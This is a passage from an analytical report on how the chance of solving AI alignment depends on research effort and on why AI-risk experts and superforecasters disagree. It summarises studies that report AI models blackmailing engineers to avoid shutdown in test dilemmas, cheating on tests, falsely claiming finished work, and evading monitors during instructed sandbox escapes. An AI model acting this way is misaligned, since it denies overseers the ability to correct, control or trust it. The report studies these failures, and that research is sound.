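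In a follow-up, the institute used the result of an experiment as the condition. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak after seeing the results. They predicted that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. The forecasters were right to treat the condition as evidence, because the trial would show what AI can do rather than change it. Alignment researchers could similarly ask how the odds of success would change if an AI system passed or failed a particular safety test.

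*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered many more risks and used a vaguer condition. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years, first with business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations." They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with the mitigations. A catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The drop from 18 to five is hard to interpret, because it would include a risk that fell from 11 to 9 percent but not one that fell from 60 to 12 percent.

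Surveys about alignment have used weaker designs. AI Impacts randomly assigned its extinction questions, but they didn't specify how much safety research to assume. In separate surveys, Bensinger and Carlier et al. asked all their respondents the same question with a condition about research effort, along with a question without one. People who answer two questions like these in a row may feel they should give different numbers.

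AI Impacts could avoid this by telling half of its respondents to assume present funding and the other half to assume ten times as much, giving a lottery as the reason for the funding level. With 700 people in each half, and answers that varied as much as in 2023, it could probably detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Shah and the respondents to the 2020 survey expected one community's work to have a larger effect than that. The experiment would measure researchers' beliefs about effort, which could be wrong.

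## Whether more research buys a higher chance of success

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, even to within a factor of ten. That uncertainty is enough to draw a rough curve of the chance of success against research effort, and experiments on recent models give some idea of how the real curve might differ.

### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*, and that people get nowhere until their effort reaches *D*, when they solve the problem completely. Since nobody knows *D* beforehand, the expected chance of success rises smoothly with effort.

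Someone who can't even guess the order of magnitude of *D* should spread their probability widely. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no factor of ten gets more than 30 percent. The simplest way to pass it is to give every factor of ten within some range the same probability, so that *D* is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. If *x* is the least work that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most that could be needed, the chance of success after *z* units of work is

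P(success) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

An illustrative range for alignment is from *x* = 100 researcher-years to *y* = 100 million. It contains six factors of ten, and each gets a sixth of the probability.

| Total research (researcher-years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 2 million (the effort in Bensinger's survey) | 72% |
| 100 million | 100% |

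Every doubling of total researcher-years adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, so the gain from each additional researcher-year falls quickly as the total grows. A thousand extra researcher-years add 0.7 points when 10,000 have already been done, and 0.07 points when 100,000 have.

Past research already covers part of this range. The forum essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years have gone into alignment and safety so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. These figures come from rough estimates by AI models, which disagreed a lot. If 10,000 is right and the problem is still unsolved, we can rule out the two lowest factors of ten and give each of the other four a quarter of the probability. The chance of success by 2 million researcher-years then falls from 72 to 58 percent, but the next doubling of research adds 7.5 percentage points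 instead of 5.

Doubling the total amount of research is much harder than doubling the size of the field. If researchers do 2,000 researcher-years of work annually, the total goes from 10,000 to 20,000 in five years, which gives the 7.5 percent chance. If the field were twice as large throughout those years, the total would reach 30,000 and the chance would be 12 percent, a little over 4 points higher.

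Cotton-Barratt points out that removing the low end of the range is valid only if people would recognise a solution when they had one. Yudkowsky doubts that they would, at least for alignment. The even spread is also wrong if people know something about the limits of *D*. A problem may include a large routine part that nobody can skip, in which case small efforts have no chance. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to work, so the chance of success jumps once people have the resources to carry it out. Some people hope whole-brain emulation would be such a method for alignment.

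Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that diminishing returns are a reason to work on existential risks early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and more people will probably work on it later. If dangerous AI comes soon, little research will have been done by then, so each additional researcher-year will make more difference.

### If alignment might be trivial or impossible

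The even spread leaves out the possibilities that alignment needs no dedicated research and that it is impossible, both of which many people take seriously. The table shows what happens when each gets some of the probability and the rest stays spread between 100 and 100 million researcher-years. For simplicity, it ignores the work already done.

| Trivial | Impossible | At 10,000 | At 100,000 | At 2 million | Gain per doubling |
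|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% | 72% | 5 points |
| 20% | 0% | 47% | 60% | 77% | 4 points |
| 0% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 43% | 3 points |
| 20% | 40% | 33% | 40% | 49% | 2 points |

People who hold the views in the first and last rows would both give a 33 percent chance of success at 10,000 researcher-years, but one expects doubling the research to help two and a half times as much as the other does. Their disagreement is a milder version of the one between Omar and Ruth, who gave the same overall estimate but drew different curves.

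A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the forum version of Cotton-Barratt's essay, asked him how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the problem can be solved. If the probability of that is *p*, the value of working on the problem is *p* times what it would be if the problem were certainly solvable.

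Each failure should also lower *p*. Someone who starts with a 40 percent chance that alignment is impossible should raise it to 50 percent after 10,000 researcher-years without success, and to 57 percent after 100,000. But the next doubling after 10,000 still has a 3.8 percent chance of success, up from the 3 percent estimated at the start, because the failures have also ruled out the low values of *D*. In practice, people should often change their minds by less than this, since a failed attempt may only show that one approach was bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives an economic model in which a problem-solver can't tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem is hard.

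Alignment could also consist of several problems. If there are two unrelated problems that must both be solved, and each gets its own 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of solving both is 0.33 × 0.33, or 11 percent. With 2 million each, it is 51 percent. Doubling the effort on each from 10,000 adds 3.6 points, while doubling it from 2 million adds 7.4. With more problems, doublings at low effort add even less, which is closer to what MIRI's staff seem to have in mind, where moderate efforts achieve almost nothing.

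### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Researchers at Anthropic often discuss alignment's difficulty by comparing it with past projects. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, later drew a graph with five points on the scale: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is an unsolved question in computer science about whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve.)

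*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to quantify the scale, again using AI models' rough estimates. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about two centuries, mostly by boiler inspectors. Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million, including the earlier rocketry it built on. If the even spread is right and 10,000 researcher-years have failed to solve alignment, there is a 12 percent chance that alignment is no harder than steam-engine safety, a 52 percent chance that it lies between that and Apollo, and a 36 percent chance that it is harder than Apollo. The essay's author guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done, which implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, a few times as much as steam-engine safety. But the author doesn't expect the field to finish in time and wants it to grow at more than double its present rate.

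Person-years are a poor measure of how hard P versus NP is. Mathematicians have put perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 into it, far fewer than NASA put into Apollo, but it belongs near the top of the scale because it seems to need new ideas that money and people can't readily produce. That limit is less clear now than when Olah drew the graph. The essay mentions work on the permanent and the determinant, two quantities computed from a grid of numbers, as a hopeful line of attack. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the main open conjecture in that area, in November 2026. So a very large amount of AI labour may sometimes supply the missing ideas. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable check for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

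Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). He accepts that current models are mostly well aligned. If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would put its difficulty between trivial and building the steam engine, and he wouldn't expect to fail. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

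Hubinger's reason is that the hard parts haven't come up yet. People can still check what models do by reading the record of their actions, which won't work for systems much smarter than the people checking. In early 2024, he estimated the odds that each of three routes to misalignment would be a catastrophic problem. He put 5 to 10 percent on a model becoming misaligned through pretraining alone, and has since cut that to 1 to 5 percent. He put 10 to 15 percent on further training accidentally bringing out a misaligned character, which researchers have seen only in forms that were easy to spot. His highest figure, 20 to 25 percent, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards gathering resources and influence. In 2025, he thought developers had barely begun such training.

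Good behaviour by current models is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic has warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Jan Leike, one of the more hopeful people in the field, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman.

Measuring difficulty in person-years also leaves out how many failures people can survive. Steam engines often exploded and killed people, and engineers learned from the explosions. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that humanity could easily fail even if alignment is only that hard, because developers aren't taking the problem seriously enough and methods that work on today's systems may not work on a superintelligence.

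### What the model leaves out

In Cotton-Barratt's model, ten people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for ten years. Research often doesn't work this way. For example, alignment might take 20,000 researcher-years and include ten six-month experiments, each of which needs the results of the one before. The experiments alone would take five years, so a field of 4,000 people could finish the whole job in five years, but a larger field could not finish it sooner. This is a large part of the case for gaining time rather than only hiring researchers, and the case gets stronger as AI makes labour cheaper.

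Some safety research also speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Anthropic warned in 2023 that developers must avoid this, and described a long-running debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique made models better behaved and more profitable. Anthropic thinks it was real safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it. Whether such work helps on balance depends on how much it shortens the time left for other research. For example, a field that has done 10,000 researcher-years of work, adds 4,000 a year, and has five years left before someone builds superintelligence will end with 30,000. An extra project worth 5,000 researcher-years would raise that to 35,000, but if its results brought superintelligence forward by 15 months, the field would lose the same amount of normal work.

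The model also treats alignment's difficulty as unrelated to the speed of AI progress, but the two may well be linked. For instance, if researchers can learn little about large systems from small experiments, both alignment and capabilities research will be slow. Alignment researchers would then have more time in the cases where alignment takes longer.

A link between hard alignment and slow AI progress makes optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic. Suppose fast progress allows 100,000 researcher-years of alignment work, much of it done by AI systems, and slow progress allows 10 million. An optimist thinks alignment takes either 10,000 or 1 million researcher-years. If all four combinations are equally likely, only fast progress with hard alignment fails, so the chance of success is 75 percent. If hard alignment always comes with slow progress, that combination never happens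 and success is certain. A pessimist thinks alignment takes either 1 million or 100 million researcher-years. Without the link, only slow progress with easier alignment succeeds, so the chance is 25 percent. With the link, easier alignment always comes with fast progress, which leaves too little time for it, and the chance falls to zero.

The opposite relationship is also possible. If intelligence depends on a few simple principles, someone might discover them suddenly, and AI would then improve very fast while alignment remained hard.

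### What specialists think more money would achieve

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which kinds of technical work on AI reliability and security deserve more money. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. Each respondent rated about five areas on average, scoring each from 1 to 5.

Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements." 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both.

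Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Respondents thought eight areas were very important but not tractable with $10 million. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting a model's files from theft. Others involved understanding models deeply, including how to find information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Progress in these would be especially useful against hidden misalignment, and O'Brien and colleagues think they need larger programmes lasting several years.

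The survey didn't ask for the odds that alignment will succeed, and a high tractability score is weak evidence of them. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $10 million buys 50 researcher-years. In the model, adding those to the present 10,000 would raise the chance of success by about 0.05 percentage points, yet someone could reasonably call the resulting work a significant advance. Many areas also had only three or four ratings, mostly from people O'Brien and colleagues had invited because they had published in the field. The results weakly support the view that feasible effort helps. They don't count against MIRI's view, since its staff could agree that $10 million would produce better tests and still expect the tests to miss what matters.

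### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, the amount of research could double many times in a few years. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this research, using ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Methods couldn't rely on copying a stronger model's behaviour, and they didn't count if they made the small model noticeably less capable.

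The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a test the agents never saw. The improvements also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven of these misbehaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

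Chen and colleagues don't treat the human researchers' and agents' results as directly comparable. The human researchers submitted a plan and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and preserved its abilities.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This may be the study's most encouraging result, because plans to automate alignment depend on each generation of AI helping to align a stronger one. But the early version had already had some alignment training, the gap in ability between the two models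 was small, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If the field spent as much again as it has spent so far, and each dollar bought 37 times as much research, the total would rise from 10,000 researcher-years to about 380,000, and the model would give a 40 percent chance of success instead of 7.5 percent. This estimate is far too optimistic. The $4 excludes the computing power for the experiments, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a person's. Most importantly, the agents worked on problems where a score measured their progress.

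Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the important failures appear only in tasks that last for days, because each attempt will take longer to test. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. The results fairly strongly support the view that developers can fix failures they can measure, but only slightly support the idea that automated research will fix the rest. They give someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks the hidden problems are decisive, very little reason to change their mind.

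*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the unmeasured part could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. Before deploying a new system, somebody has to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. They can't safely test this directly, so they have to judge how much weight to give indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in judging this. AIs trained on human approval would learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

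AI systems' mistakes also tend to coincide, since copies of one model share the same training. If ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of missing a misaligned system, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10 percent. A thousand more studies based on that assumption wouldn't reduce this chance, but would probably make people more confident.

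Later results might expose such mistakes only after a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this without testing it experimentally, and they don't estimate how likely the failure is. They do cite signs of it in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. People caught these errors, so the examples show that AIs doing research can be unreliable, but not that their errors will go unnoticed.

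The argument is a good reason to doubt that a doubling of research by AI would help alignment as much as a doubling by people. It moderately favours Kokotajlo's view that developers need time to check the first AI researchers carefully, over the view that developers can just run more of them. It doesn't favour giving up on automation, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to make automation work. Hubinger also supports automation, but thinks people must keep working on the hard problems themselves, partly because otherwise they won't know what to ask the AI researchers to do or be able to tell how well the work is going.

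### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of alignment research depends heavily on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

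Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

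Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models developed different values from identical alignment training because they had earlier been trained on documents describing different principles.

These results support the view that alignment is tractable, since fairly small projects found methods that worked much better than the obvious one. They count somewhat against relying on commercial pressure alone. A company that wanted only to pass the blackmail test could have trained on similar dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues found that this can lower the measured rate without making the model much better elsewhere. Such training would also have made the test less useful as a warning. The experiments used older models whose misbehaviour was easy to see, so they provide little evidence about a system that hides its goals.

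Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes techniques chosen because they generalized surprisingly well, but Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to typical results. Together, the two sources suggest that the right method makes an enormous difference and that developers don't yet find it reliably. This favours the view that success depends on effort over the view that ordinary product work will be enough.

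The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

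The institute's report is the strongest evidence here against the view that ordinary effort will be enough, because that view assumes developers will see failures while they are small. In 2025, Hubinger listed misaligned reasoning that models wrote out openly as one of the things that made their misbehaviour easy to detect. The report doesn't settle whether extra effort would succeed, since researchers may develop better monitoring, and the models were following instructions to escape, not pursuing goals of their own. But it suggests that *D* isn't fixed. If each new generation of models doubles the work that alignment takes, researchers have to double their total work to date just to keep the same chance of success.

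## Why debate did not close the gap between experts and superforecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue about AI risk for eight weeks, to test whether people disagree about it because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the "concerned" half's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent. The "skeptical" half's median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

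All 11 skeptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Several of the concerned participants also had strong records of short-range forecasting, so the groups weren't cleanly divided between experts and skilled forecasters.

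The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them was much wider than the one between typical experts and superforecasters. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous didn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after deciding that some of the danger they had in mind was a takeover of this kind.

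### Eight weeks of argument

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute asked the skeptics to read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds.

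Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly for this reason. The debate therefore probably lowered the concerned group's median by less than the five points it fell. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their mean fell slightly while their median rose.

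At the end of the debate, both groups listed the best arguments for each position, and their lists mostly matched. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

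The omitted argument matters because it reverses the skeptics' main argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant called the two ways of thinking "default-failure" and "default-success." Multiplying the chances of the steps needed for catastrophe tends to give a low risk, while doing the same for the steps needed for survival tends to give a high one.

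### Alignment, society and the next thousand years

The concerned participants thought alignment was a hard technical problem that nobody knew how to solve. One pointed out that many very competent people had worked on it with very limited progress. The skeptics expected ordinary research, testing and restrictions to work well enough, and one complained that experts underrated guardrails that were very good but not perfect. They accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals, but saw no convincing reason why such goals would be much more likely than harmless ones.

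Some skeptics also argued that deception takes effort, so a deceptive AI would perform worse than an honest one and developers would catch it. That argument looks weaker now, because the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests suggest that models are getting better at evading monitors as they become more capable.

The skeptics expected society to respond as the danger grew. The concerned participants thought that companies were reckless and that money and strategic rivalry would push them to continue. The median skeptic saw a 20 percent chance that, by 2100, someone would have developed powerful AI but society would not have widely deployed it, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The median concerned participant put this chance at 4 percent.

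The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The institute asked about severe outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing, whether caused by misaligned AI or by people misusing it. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptics |
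|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A severe outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| A severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No severe outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups thought a terrible outcome was fairly likely eventually. The skeptics expected it to take far longer, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and businesses would adopt AI slowly. If they are right about the timing, alignment researchers may have centuries instead of decades. The skeptics' low estimates for this century may therefore partly reflect how much research they expect people to do before AI becomes dominant.

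But the agreement depends on the broad list of outcomes as well as the longer period. The groups' median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were 12 percent and 0.02 percent. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of that gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity, giving 32 percent and 1 percent.

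### Events that would change people's minds

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table shows six of them. Without assuming that any of these events would happen, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and the median skeptic at 0.10 percent.

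| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Skeptics' risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| A good language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 10% / 5% | 8% | 0.10% |
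| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 5% / 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |

None of the three events about alignment would have changed the median skeptic's estimate of 0.10 percent. The low starting point doesn't fully explain this, since the skeptics said they would halve their estimate if corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level. They seem to have thought either that people would solve alignment anyway or that catastrophe didn't depend on it. The concerned group, by contrast, would have lowered its estimate by more than nine-tenths if there were an agreed solution to alignment.

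That doesn't tell us how much research it would take to find a solution. The 2 percent reflects both what participants thought a solution would achieve and how far they trusted the experts who would decide whether one existed, since the concerned group would choose those experts. Similarly, the question about violent language required a theoretical reason to think the model would hold up against any input, and several people took that to mean that researchers would understand language models far better than they did in 2023.

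Resolving the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for the pair of opponents that Rosenberg and colleagues used to represent them. Most of the expected narrowing would come from the event not happening, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to about 23 percent. If it did happen, the median skeptic's estimate would be ten times as high, but the skeptic thought that very unlikely.

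One question was whether five researchers, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, would halve their estimates. Learning the answer would widen the disagreement by about 10 percent on average. Participants thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, in which case the concerned group would become more worried and the skeptics wouldn't change their views. One skeptic explained that these researchers hadn't been persuasive so far, so it wouldn't matter if they changed their minds without a good reason.

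Both groups said they would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. This is reasonable if you think the other side reasons badly, but it means that a large shift in alignment researchers' views could leave most superforecasters' views unchanged. A forum essay, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, remarks that people who disagree often "see the world differently," a difference that a shared list of events may not capture.

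Participants' predictions about their own reactions weren't very reliable. Many in the concerned group said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention to AI. The institute also asked about two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour. The finding that the best crux explains about 5 percent of the gap is therefore only a rough guide to what would happen if that question were settled.

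### Asking experts which events matter

The institute also searched more systematically for informative events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate. They usually did this for successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, which produced a branching diagram called a conditional tree. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

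They scored each event by how much uncertainty it would remove. If someone gives catastrophe a probability *p*, their uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when they are certain either way and highest at 50 percent. Suppose an event has probability *c*, and the person would put the risk at *p₁* if it happened and *p₀* if it didn't. The share of their uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove is

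1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent, gives an agreed alignment solution a 5 percent chance of appearing, and would lower their estimate to 2 percent if it did. To be consistent, they must put the risk at about 26 percent if it doesn't appear. The solution scores only 2 percent, despite its large effect on their estimate, because they don't expect it to appear. If they gave it an even chance, it would score about 30 percent.

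Fifteen of the 21 experts proposed events related to alignment, such as the development of tools for understanding the largest language models, the rise of a generation of young researchers who take safety seriously, and a proof that the problem can't practically be solved. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 debate, then rated a shortlist of questions, and eleven concerned experts each rated a few of the same ones. Two of the events show how differently the groups thought about alignment.

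| Event by 2070 | Group | Chance of the event | Effect on extinction risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system is both broadly capable and, by tests and expert opinion, aligned | Experts | 46% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |
| | Superforecasters | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.4% |
| AI spending is very high, experts think alignment is hard, and politicians pay little attention | Experts | 19% | × 4.2 | 10.2% |
| | Superforecasters | 38% | × 1.3 | 0.5% |

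The answers about aligned AI are unusually close to a forecast of alignment success. They imply that even the concerned experts saw a 54 percent chance, on average, that by 2070 somebody will have built a capable system that most safety researchers are fairly confident is truly aligned. The superforecasters' answers imply 66 percent. But the capability tests were exam questions and coding problems, so the system needn't be superintelligent. The safety researchers could also be wrong that it's aligned, and one aligned system wouldn't make the others safe. Only six experts answered, and the question didn't specify how much research anyone would do.

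The superforecasters thought extinction was slightly less likely if no aligned system existed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest they took this condition to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the wording of the question.

Their answers about high spending and political neglect are harder to explain that way. The superforecasters thought this outcome was twice as likely as the experts did, but expected it to raise the risk by much less. They responded similarly to Carlsmith's premises, accepting that alignment might be hard but doubting that catastrophe would follow.

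For comparison, the superforecasters rated popular questions from public forecasting sites. One asked whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. It scored higher than the other questions from those sites, but only 0.28 percent. The experts didn't rate it, so we don't know how much such an announcement would have changed their minds. An announcement should score well below an actual solution, since a company can be wrong about its success or have commercial reasons to claim it.

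The superforecasters' highest-scoring event was one in which AI kills more than a million people and experts consider the response useless. On average, they thought this would multiply the risk by 23, though one strong opinion contributed much of the high score. McCaslin and colleagues say that skeptics tended to see alignment as a technical problem much like others people have solved. People who think this will naturally learn more from evidence of harm than from evidence of research progress.

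The scores are rough. When the same superforecasters rated the events due by 2030 twice, first after about a minute's thought and later after about 20 minutes, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. Two of them also raised their overall estimates between July 2023 and spring 2024, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. They may have been reacting to events or to the exercise of thinking through combinations of scenarios. Superforecasters who barely moved during a debate can still change their minds later.

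### Whether people worry more once they know the arguments

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some AI researchers are unconcerned because they haven't come across the main ideas in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned.

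Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own that people could always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Yet 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who did not know the field's vocabulary.

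Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. But the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about them. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The institute's debate is some evidence that knowledge alone would not close the gap. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and could summarise them well, but barely changed their estimates. However, the institute had picked them because they gave low estimates even after hearing some of the arguments in the tournament. Someone new to the arguments might react more strongly.

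### Whose judgment has earned weight

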